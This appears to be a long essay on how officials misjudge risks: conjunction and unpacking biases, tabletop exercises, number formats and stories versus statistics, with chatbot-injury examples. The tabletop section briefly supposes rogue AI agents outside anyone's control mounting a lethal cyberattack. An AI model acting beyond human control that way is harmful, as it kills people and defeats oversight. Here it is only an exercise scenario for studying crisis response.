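The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this fallacy in 1983, and professional forecasters were among the people they had tested. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they gave 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, one of two versions of a question. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three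 times as high for an event that can't be more likely. (Both are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

In the forecasters' defense, each saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may also have alerted some of them to a real danger that the others had overlooked. In that case, the 0.14% estimate was too low.

That defense doesn't work for another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which the same 147 students answered both questions. They estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second group is part of the first, so its percentage can't be higher, but 65% of the students gave it a higher one.

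The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory, partly because on some views the theory doesn't apply to single events. The heart attack question mostly avoids this objection, since it asks about a group of men. But he is right that wording matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of students made the mistake, and only 11% did among those who had also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

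### Five likely steps and twenty unlikely faults

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a scenario has five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario is about 33% likely. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11%. A reader who finds every step believable may still think the whole story is about 80% likely.

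Now suppose a system has 20 independent faults, each with a 2% chance of causing an accident this year. The chance of at least one accident is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The two chances are the same, but the 20 faults are harder to turn into a convincing scenario because none of them is likely to matter. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging risks by scenarios favors a chain of likely steps over a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. A scenario can therefore make people overestimate the sequence it describes and underestimate the overall danger.

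A briefer can reduce the first error by cutting details. The essay *Burdensome Details* suggests asking where each detail came from. If a scenario says that a faulty update arrives on the Friday before a public holiday, the briefer should have a reason for choosing that day. She can keep the Friday to make the story easier to picture, but should tell readers that it is an example and not part of the forecast.

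### Breaking a vague risk into parts

Describing many ways to fail reduces the risk of overlooking some, but it can also make failure seem more likely than it is. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people judge the likelihood of descriptions of events rather than of the events themselves. "Death from an accident" usually seems less likely than "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", although they mean the same thing. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category into specific possibilities "unpacking".

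Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors. The doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last 50% on average. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. That group gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. Appendicitis is a standard explanation for such pain, so the longer list probably reminded doctors of an important possibility.

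Unpacking can also inflate the total. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians to each judge only one of four possible outcomes for a man who had just had a heart attack.

| Outcome | Average estimate | Rescaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% | 9% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% | 16% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% | 34% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% | 42% |
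| Total | 164% | About 100% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the chances should total 100%. All four estimates were also higher than the published frequencies. Dividing each estimate by 1.64 brings the total to 100%, but doesn't necessarily make the estimates correct.

Medical students' estimates totaled 99% when there were only two possible outcomes, surviving or dying in hospital. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found exceptions where estimates for two outcomes did not add up to 100% and sometimes fell short. The inflation is therefore only a tendency, and subtracting a standard amount would not reliably correct it.

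Unpacking can affect decisions too. When medical students read about a woman with fever and a headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the text named only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% if it also named four more serious ones.

A briefer who unpacks "chatbot harms" into ten kinds of injury should therefore unpack "no harm" as well, perhaps into tests that catch a fault, users who ignore bad advice and doctors who correct it. Redelmeier and colleagues advise comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. Asking for numbers of cases instead of probabilities should help, since Tversky and Koehler found that estimates of frequency were less inflated than estimates of probability. Members also need a line for "anything else", because in older research on diagrams of how systems can fail, people hardly noticed when whole branches were missing.

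### Exercises in which officials play through an incident

Officials can also act out a scenario. In a tabletop exercise, they take the roles of decision makers and discuss an invented crisis while a facilitator gives them updates.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such exercises at RAND, a US research organization. The participants, who included current and former senior officials, played members of the US National Security Council for two hours. At first they knew only that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Later they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible.

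Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's help in shutting down networks if a rogue AI was behind it. They saw that they could not do both, and many called for better ways to trace an attack quickly.

Other exercises have revealed similar gaps. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks. In another report titled *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-generated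 virus, and the 119 participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

Some exercises directly inform plans. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises on AI security incidents to help it write a guide for governments and companies, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

These exercises show what officials would lack in a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is, because the organizers decide that it happens. Acting it out may even make the crisis seem more likely, if Carroll's results carry over from imagination to role-play. Agreement among the players isn't reassuring either, since it may only mean that they all heard the same story. Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help* describes a RAND Europe game about regulating AI tools, such as automated transcription of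 doctor visits, in which players typically agreed within minutes.

There is little evidence that exercises improve judgment. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions, not from estimates that players gave before and after. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI development, but leaves the evaluation of the game's effect on players to later work. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, published an argument that advocates of wargaming for civilian disasters have not clearly shown that it works better than existing planning tools. Games do persuade people, though. According to PolicyEd, senior decision makers often rely on lessons from games they have played, and organizations have changed the rules to influence the results.

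Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about a book Soares co-wrote on the danger of human extinction from AI. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. As in the science-funding experiment, newcomers moved most. Such changes in opinion are easy to measure, but there is no agreed reference value for this risk, so the survey can't show which group moved in the right direction.

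### An example: a faulty chatbot update

Suppose a briefer wants to warn a committee that a chatbot update could injure many people at once. She starts from a recorded incident, the death of the woman in Seattle who was reducing her seizure medication. ChatGPT's role in the death is only alleged, so the briefer borrows just the kind of advice involved and tells the committee that she invented the rest.

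She then lists what would have to happen for such advice to injure hundreds of extra people in a year, and asks people likely to know about each step. Someone who tests chatbots can estimate how often updates make medical answers worse, and a hospital pharmacist how soon staff would link a series of seizures to a chatbot.

Each estimate must assume that the earlier steps have happened. A fault subtle enough to escape the company's tests is also harder for users to spot, so the usual rate at which users report faults would be too high an estimate.

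Finally, she writes several branches that cover every possibility without overlapping. All the figures are invented, and the last column shows the change from the usual 800 injuries a year.

| Branch | Calculation | Chance | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update makes the chatbot ask which drug the user takes and refer them to a doctor | 0.3 | 30% | 200 fewer |
| Updates make no important difference | 0.5 | 50% | None |
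| An update makes the advice worse, but tests catch it | 0.2 × 0.5 | 10% | None |
| Tests miss it, but complaints lead to a fix within a week | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 6% | 20 more |
| Complaints fail, but hospitals spot the pattern within a month | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 2% | 100 more |
| Nobody spots it for months | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 2% | 1,500 more |

The most dramatic story, in the last row, would happen in about 2% of such years. If each of its four probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the range is about 0.9% to 4.5%.

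Multiplying each chance by its change in injuries and adding the results gives an average of about 27 fewer injuries a year. A committee that read only the last row might want to freeze all updates, which would also prevent the improvement in the first row. If it read the whole table, it might instead require hospitals to report suspected chatbot injuries, so that someone would notice the pattern sooner.

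The briefer should write the first branch as vividly as the last and at about the same length. In the story of the improved chatbot, the man with epilepsy might ask how to stop his medication, learn that stopping suddenly is dangerous and call his doctor the next morning. She should print each branch's probability beside its story and, as with testimony, collect members' own estimates first.

The steps also make disagreements easier to settle. If a member still thinks the last branch has a 20% chance, the briefer can ask which step she would change. If she accepts the 20% chance of a harmful update, her estimate for the last branch is right only if the tests, users and hospitals are all certain to miss it.

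## Presenting the numbers

The table of branches for the faulty update will help a committee only if its members give 1,500 extra injuries much more weight than 20. Officials respond more strongly to bigger numbers, but far less than proportionally, and they give surprisingly little attention to where the numbers came from.

### How officials value ten times the impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies. They invited 1,469 employees, mostly through the people in charge of evidence at each agency, so the participants were probably better than most officials at reading evaluations.

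Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programs, such as community care for people with Alzheimer's disease. Bullet points gave the number of people the program reached, how long its effects lasted and what kind of outcome it changed. Some programs changed the outcome that mattered, such as joining a health group, while others changed only a step toward it, such as clicking on an ad for the group. For the latter, the description also gave the number of clicks per new member. Toma and Bell varied these features at random, so versions of the same program differed in impact by a factor of up to 1,000. For each program, the officials chose the highest cost at which it would still be worth funding, with options from "less than $1,000" to $1 billion.

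Toma and Bell measured impact in person-years. Suppose a program reaches a million people, raises the share who click by 10 percentage points and has effects that last a year, and one click in 100 leads to a new member:

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 year = 1,000 person-years

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each valuation against the logarithm of the impact. The slope of that line is the elasticity to impact, and the method assumes that it is the same for small and large programs:

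value = constant × impact^elasticity

The officials' elasticity was 0.33 (90% interval 0.21 to 0.45), far below 1, at which value would rise in proportion to impact. At 0.33, multiplying the impact by ten multiplies the value by 10^0.33, or about 2.1, and a program with 1,000 times the impact seems worth only about ten times as much.

The government's own abstract, Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, explains 0.33 as a 33% rise in value when impact rises by 100%. That isn't quite right, because 2^0.33 is about 1.26, a rise of 26%. An elasticity can be read as a simple ratio of percentages only when the changes are small. (The Office of Evaluation Sciences also gives the number of participants as 192 on its project page, but the abstract and the paper have 191.)

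Officials were most sensitive to how long the effects lasted, with an elasticity of 0.58. The elasticity for the number of people reached was only 0.24, so reaching ten times as many people raised the value they placed on a program by a factor of about 1.7. This should worry a briefer, since the number of people injured is usually the main statistic she has.

The most sensitive quarter of officials valued programs almost in proportion to their impact, while the least sensitive quarter gave nearly the same value to programs whose impact differed a thousandfold. In a sample of 500 Americans, the elasticity was 0.21, though the difference from the officials' elasticity could be due to chance.

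### Showing options together and giving a cost per person

Toma and Bell also tested two aids. One showed two versions of the same program on a single page. The other was a calculator that listed the annual cost per person helped beside each possible total cost. The calculator added no new information, because officials could have worked out the same figures from the bullet points.

| How officials saw the program | Elasticity | Value of ten times the impact |
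|---|---|---|
| Alone, with no aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the cost per person | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Beside another version | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |
| (Exact proportion) | 1 | 10 times as much |

The paper's abstract reports a single gain of 0.20, while the government abstract reports 0.26 for the side-by-side page and 0.20 for the calculator. Both use the same data, but the paper's figure pools the two aids. The pooled figure isn't midway between the separate gains, probably because the calculation assumes that both aids shifted the value of the weakest programs equally, when the side-by-side page shifted it much more.

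Suppose an official would spend $1 million to prevent 80 chatbot injuries. At an elasticity of 0.33, she would spend $2.1 million to prevent 800, so the amount per injury falls from $12,500 to about $2,700. If a calculator raised the elasticity to 0.53, she would spend 3.4 times as much on the larger harm as on the smaller one. In the experiment, the aids left the value placed on the highest-impact programs almost unchanged and cut the value placed on the lowest-impact ones by roughly 70%. She might therefore still spend $2.1 million on the 800 injuries, rather than $3.4 million, and only $630,000 on the 80. The aids look more useful for a body that overspends on small harms than for one that underspends on large ones.

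An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, since an official may value launching a program whatever its size, or may have a fixed budget. Toma and Bell reply that settled preferences would not have changed just because a calculator did some arithmetic. In a separate survey of 250 members of the public, the typical respondent thought that ten times the impact should mean ten times the value. Participants may have guessed the answer the researchers wanted from the side-by-side page, since the two versions differed in only one feature, but this is less of a concern for the calculator. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* points out that the experiment captured something close to first impressions, without the politics that shape a real budget.

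Using an aid did not make officials more sensitive to impact when they later valued a program without it. A briefer should therefore include the comparison in every paper instead of teaching it once. For example, one safeguard might cost $1 million a year and prevent 20 injuries, while another costs $6 million and prevents 300. Printing the two together, with their costs of $50,000 and $20,000 per injury prevented, makes it clear that the more expensive safeguard is better value. Using both aids together worked best in the public sample, raising the elasticity from 0.21 to 0.60.

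Members who use a calculator also focus on the factors it includes. If the first safeguard prevents deaths and the second prevents rashes, members who compare cost per injury will choose the wrong one, so the calculation needs to include severity.

### Ways to write 0.15%

OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, or 1.2 million people a week, covers users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, not users whom ChatGPT harmed. Even when readers know this, the figure can seem negligible as a percentage or enormous as a number of people.

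| Format | The figure | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.15% of weekly users | Hides how many people there are |
| Count | 1.2 million people a week | Hides the other 799 million users |
| 1 in X | 1 in 667 users | Tends to seem likelier than the same percentage |
| Common denominator | 15 in 10,000 users | Still hides the total |
| Icon array | 15 colored dots among 10,000 | Can seem smaller than the number, or larger if the other dots are missing |
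| Familiar risk | "Less likely than a car accident" | Often compares different periods or different kinds of event |

Most of the evidence on these formats comes from medicine. Researchers on the Making Numbers Meaningful project reviewed 316 articles, published up to 2020, on how to explain health probabilities to patients and the public. One of the project's reviews, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), found strong evidence that an event seems more likely when its probability is written as "1 in X" than as a percentage or a rate per 100 or 1,000. Sixteen findings showed this effect and six did not. Percentages and rates per 100 made events seem equally likely.

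If a committee already overrates a harm, writing "1 in 667" will probably make its error worse.

The "1 in X" format also makes comparison harder. OpenAI's figure for possible psychosis or mania, 0.07%, becomes 1 in 1,429, and a hurried reader may take the larger number for the larger risk. With a common denominator, the two groups are 15 and 7 in 10,000. Ancker, Benda and colleagues found that people calculate better with rates when the denominators match (*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, 2025). Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence that rates also work better than percentages and "1 in X" for working out differences (*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, 2025). But in one large study, people answered questions about differences better from percentages in a table, so it makes sense to print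 both rates and percentages.

Natural frequencies, in the strict sense of counts that all come from the same group of people, help with a harder problem. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal users, few members could work out from the percentages alone what share of its flags are right. It is much easier if they read in the note that, of a million users, the detector correctly flags 1,350 and wrongly flags about 1,000. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports an experiment in which medical students solved 7% of such problems when they read probabilities and 45%, still less than half, when they read natural frequencies.

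An icon array shows everyone in a group as a dot or figure and colors those affected. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends arrays because they reduce denominator neglect, the habit of noticing how many people are affected and overlooking how many are not. Ancker and colleagues found that a full array makes a chance seem smaller when it replaces the number, but makes no difference when it is added to a rate. An array of only the affected people makes the chance seem larger. A newspaper graphic of 1.2 million dots would do this because it would leave out everyone unaffected, while a full grid of 100 by 100 would have 15 colored dots.

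Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that comparing a risk with the chance of another event, such as a car accident, doesn't by itself change how likely the risk seems. Graphics that place several risks along a scale do raise concern, but it is unclear whether the comparison or the graphic causes this.

Almost any familiar risk would be a poor comparison for the 0.15%, which is the share of people who show signs of distress in a week. The chance of a car accident, for example, is usually given per year and concerns accidents rather than distress. The share of the general public who show the same signs in a week would be a fairer comparison, if someone had measured it in the same way.

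A briefer could write: "OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 15 in every 10,000 ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people. We don't know how many of them ChatGPT helped or harmed."

### Big effects and weak evidence

A clearly presented number can still come from a bad study, and officials often fail to notice. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment with 1,713 US local policymakers. Each participant saw four tables comparing two invented programs to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout, with 15 facts about each program. The facts varied at random, and participants chose which program to recommend, if either.

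| Difference between programs | Rise in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favorable politics instead of unfavorable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 people in the study instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 points (not significant) |

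Participants found a large effect as persuasive when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomized experiment. They also rated programs with large effects as better tested (by 0.33 standard deviations), though the programs differed only in effect size.

The finding that effect size mattered most in Spohn and colleagues' study is compatible with Toma and Bell's finding that officials were very insensitive to impact. Spohn and colleagues compared a large effect with none at all, on programs that participants saw together. Someone can reliably prefer the larger effect without knowing how much more it is worth.

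The wording of the effect mattered too. In the eviction version, a large effect cut the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5%, a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. Participants were over ten points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when they read it as a percentage change than when they read it in percentage points or standard deviations. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found the same preference for relative differences in health research. If chatbot injuries rise from 40 to 60 per million users, a campaigner will say "up 50%" and the company will say "20 more per million". A briefer should give members both rates.

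Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part. Of those participants, 2.5% held elected office and 72% leaned Democratic. But elected politicians elsewhere do no better. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less credit to unrepresentative samples, imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. More professionalized politicians were no better at telling the two apart.

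A briefer therefore can't expect members to discount a weak estimate because she warns them about its quality. She should check the evidence first and leave out any dramatic figure she would not rely on herself.

### Reading the data to fit a belief

Members also misread good data when they dislike what it shows. Casper Mondrup Dahlmann and Niels Bjørn Grund Petersen, writing on the political science site Good Authority, describe a survey of 954 Danish local politicians. The politicians compared parents' satisfaction with two schools, one of which had clearly done better. Most read the figures correctly when the schools were labelled "School A" and "School B". When the labels were "Public School" and "Private School", they often misread the same figures in line with their views on public services.

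In another experiment, about rehabilitation after surgery, politicians received one, three or five pieces of information that all favored the same provider. Those who received more information relied more on their existing attitudes. A sample of 1,000 Danish citizens behaved in much the same way.

Skill with numbers does not stop people from reading data to suit their opinions. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* reports that among people who were better with numbers, correct answers depended more on whether the data suited their opinions. Replacing an ordinary table with a different display multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.7 for data on crime and 2.0 for data on a rash, but the study found no clear sign that it reduced this extra bias.

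The Danish experiment suggests an easy precaution. A briefer can show members the injury rates of "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B", have each member write down which is safer, and only then name the companies. Members with strong views about one company will at least have read its numbers correctly once.

### Experts who prefer words

Witnesses and companies often describe a harm as "rare" or an improvement as "substantial" without giving a figure. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) studies when experts do this. In the experiment, 145 academics received the results of real policy studies. Each wrote a number and a phrase describing the size of the effect, then chose which to send to a policymaker, who had to guess the true size. Some academics earned more if the guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

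According to the Policymakers Lab, the University of Warwick group that recruited the 66 policymakers, academics chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time when rewarded for accuracy and 41% of the time when rewarded for persuasion. Most were unwilling to lie with a number. Even when they were rewarded for persuasion, three-quarters of their numbers were no more than 10% above the truth. They were more willing to exaggerate in words, and policymakers' guesses were 22% higher when the academic had a reason to persuade them.

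If half of all experts wanted to persuade, then at these rates about three-quarters of those who chose words over numbers would be persuaders. Real experts also have innocent reasons to use words, such as being easier to follow, so it is better to ask why a number is missing than to accuse the expert of trying to persuade.

Words can mislead even when nobody intends them to. European guidance on medicines defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, but Ancker and colleagues found that people take "common" to mean more likely than that.

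Ranges also leave room for exaggeration. In a companion experiment with 1,000 members of the public, people with a reason to persuade were 30 percentage points more likely to send a range instead of a single number. If the true chance is 57%, "between 55% and 65%" is accurate but suggests 60%. Recipients who knew about the sender's incentive still didn't correct for it enough. A committee should ask every witness for a best estimate as well as a range, and for the number that any adjective stands for.

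### Denominators, decimals and averages

As in the robotaxi example, a count can rise while the risk falls, so it can mislead without a denominator. A rate without a count can mislead too. Suppose complaints about a chatbot rise from 212 to 318 in a year while its users increase from 20 million to 40 million. A company that reports only the fall from 10.6 to about 8 complaints per million users would hide the extra 106 complaints. It should print the count, the number of users and the period together for both years.

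False precision is hard to spot because a figure like "39.8 injuries per million users" sounds as if someone had counted them. Ancker and colleagues found one large study in which people remembered a percentage less well with each extra decimal place, and another in which extra digits made a chance seem larger. It would be better to write "about 40 per million, probably between 15 and 110; the range is wide mainly because we don't know how many of these injuries would have happened anyway".

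The effect of adding a range is hard to predict. In five of 12 findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, showing uncertainty made an outcome seem more likely or more worrying, and in the rest it made no difference. The note should include the range because it is true, but the best estimate should come first so that members don't focus on the 110.

An average can hide a small group that is badly hurt. The 800 yearly injuries all occur among the 400,000 people who ask about reducing a medicine. Suppose 40,000 of those people take epilepsy drugs and suffer 300 of the injuries:

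| Group | People | Injuries | Injuries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 20,000,000 | 800 | 40 |
| Ask about reducing any medicine | 400,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Ask about reducing epilepsy drugs | 40,000 | 300 | 7,500 |

The risk in the last row is nearly 190 times the average. A legislator who sees only the first row may decide that the chatbot is safe enough, while one who sees only the last may want to ban it. A legislator who sees all three rows might ask the company to change only how the chatbot answers questions about epilepsy drugs.

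Staff should choose the groups before they look at the injuries, because anyone who searches dozens of small groups will find an alarming rate by chance. If two people out of 100 in a group were injured, the rate is 2%, but the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. This uncertainty is a reason to look for more cases before writing a rule for the group.

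## Combining the formats and measuring whether judgment improved

A briefer who has a checked witness account, a scenario with probabilities and a page of clear numbers must still decide how to combine them. Researchers have often compared stories with statistics, but have mostly measured whether people paid attention, remembered the information or changed their minds. People can do all three and still misjudge how common a harm is.

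### What gets an official's attention

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and control emails described only the think tank. They measured engagement by whether someone clicked a link or signed up for a webinar.

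*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that, compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, and it treats the two as equally effective. These are relative increases, so a rise of 34% could mean going from 10% of offices to 13.4%. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which is encouraging, but so did offices in better-resourced legislatures, which need outside help least.

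In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg (2024) emailed 6,281 candidates a month before Denmark's November 2021 local elections. Each email offered a short report on schools or climate change in the candidate's region and advertised one of four kinds of content. The table shows how many candidates clicked the link.

| Advertised content | All candidates | Sitting councillors |
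|---|---|---|
| Numbers and statistics | 26.9% | 28.9% |
| What citizens think | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| What the parties think | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| What the media write | 23.2% | 18.9% |

Statistics attracted more interest than media coverage, by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 6.7), although Senninger and Seeberg had expected the parties' opinions to attract the most interest and statistics the least. The media report contained counts of newspaper articles and recent headlines but no victim's account, so the result doesn't show that politicians prefer statistics to testimony. The emails also came from university researchers, and candidates may have thought statistics were what researchers do best. In 18 follow-up interviews, politicians described hearing about a problem from citizens and then turning to statistics to understand it.

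Who tells the story may also matter. *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers' engagement* (2024) reports five trials of emails about research on drug and alcohol problems. Each trial involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, according to Brennen (2025) in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*. Policymakers clicked on the fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. They opened, clicked and replied less often when senders told someone else's story than when the email had no story. The last trial partly conflicts with this, because stories of personal experience drew more replies even when they weren't the sender's own.

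A briefer who wants legislators to come to a hearing about chatbots might therefore ask the man with epilepsy to write the invitation. But someone who clicks on his email may then overestimate the number of seizures, and none of these trials would have detected that.

### What people believe a day later

Legislators often vote days or weeks after a briefing, so a format that informs them well on the day may be of little use if they forget what they learned. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this online with 985 people. Participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of an invented product was positive, and accurate guesses could earn them $30. They knew at the start that every share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible first guess was 50%.

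For one product, participants read a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they read about a single review, including a few sentences on the reviewer's experience. In one, a reviewer named Justin was served stale fish and had a rude waiter at a sushi restaurant. Participants guessed again the next day.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the evidence justified | 22.0 points | 18.7 points |
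| Shift straight after reading | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Recalled the type of evidence and its direction | 27% | 61% |

The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports the falls of 73% for statistics and 32% for stories that Cruz cites. Only 7% of participants could repeat the exact statistic.

The first row gives the shift that probability theory would recommend, leaving aside anything the details of a story might add, so the study can test accuracy as well as memory. Straight after reading, people's shifts were close to this benchmark with both formats. A day later, their estimates had drifted back toward 50% in both cases, but further with the statistic, so on this task the story left them better calibrated.

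That advantage probably wouldn't carry over to a committee that already has a good count. The participants in Graeber and colleagues' study knew almost nothing about each product, so one review gave them new evidence, whereas the man with epilepsy is already included in the count of 800 injuries. If members remember his case but forget the count, their estimates could end up too high or too low.

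Graeber and colleagues also found that asking people to imagine a typical review while reading the statistic left its immediate effect unchanged but made more of that effect last until the next day. In a policy brief also called *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) recommend pairing a statistic with an anecdote consistent with it. They add that statistics work best shortly before people have to act.

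A story can also keep influencing people after they learn it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, had 1,500 people judge invented companies, again from a starting point of 50%. Participants saw an analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a paragraph of praise or criticism. For some companies, they then learned that the analyst had been talking about a different company, so their estimates should have returned to 50%. On average, estimates stayed 1.3 points away from 50% after a recommendation alone and 4.2 points away after a recommendation with a story.

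People were also more confident after the discredited stories, even though their estimates were less accurate. Telling them in advance that the story was about another company did not remove the effect, but making the story's tone neutral mostly did. Three extra points is a small error, but these stories were short and bland, and nobody had suffered in them. This is another reason for staff to check a witness's account before the hearing instead of correcting it afterward. Members' confidence after a moving hearing also doesn't show that they have judged the harm correctly.

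Meta-analyses of stories and statistics have mostly compared how persuasive they are. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes about health, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Freling and colleagues (2020) found that stories tended to be more persuasive when the subject was emotionally engaging, such as a severe threat to health, and statistics when it was not. Testimony about injuries is emotionally engaging, so it may well persuade a committee more than statistics do. But in these analyses, any shift in the intended direction counts as a success, even if it overshoots the truth.

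### Officials whose answers could be checked

No published experiment appears to have shown officials different accounts of a harm and then scored their estimates against a known value. The closest study is *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018). In 2016 their team interviewed 1,831 officials from 382 government organizations in Ethiopia. The team asked them for facts about the districts they served, such as the population or the number of children in primary school, and compared the answers with the census and other official data.

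Across the social and economic questions, 49% of officials were off by at least half the true value. Only about 40% of the errors were underestimates, so officials were not especially prone to guess low.

Before the interviews, the researchers had arranged for randomly selected organizations to receive the correct figures in an ordinary government circular. Errors in those organizations were 0.28 standard deviations smaller. All the improvement came from organizations with below-average management, perhaps because officials in better-managed ones already had reasons to look up the figures.

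District officials in this study also made smaller errors than federal and regional officials asked about the same districts, by about a third of a standard deviation. Rogger and Somani (2023) repeat this result in the published version, but they doubt that being near the people explains it. District offices had the power to act on what they knew, and in the offices that monitored their own work least, district officials knew no more than their colleagues in the capital. Responsibility and good management may therefore have mattered more than distance itself.

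A newer study in Ethiopia is less encouraging about briefings. In *Don't Know, Don't Care?*, Agness, Dupas and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments that gave local officials information about local conditions and the services citizens wanted. The officials showed little demand for the information and did not update their beliefs or change their policies after receiving it. One possible reason for the difference is that senior officials had sent Rogger and Somani's circulars, which gave staff a reason to read them. Whatever the reason, a briefer can't assume that members have absorbed a figure just because it was in their papers.

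*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested a different skill in 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. They were overconfident in both cases, but more so about statements they believed. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

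The security officials got individual feedback on their biases, which gave them a reason to take part, and participation was above 90% in most groups. An oversight body could offer its members the same kind of feedback.

### A briefing procedure

Each step below has some evidence or a practical reason behind it, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Members privately write down how common and how severe they think the harm is, with a range for each.** Without these answers, nobody can tell later whether the briefing helped. They need to be private because members who hear the chair's figure may move toward it. Staff can spend two minutes beforehand explaining how often officials' ranges are too narrow.
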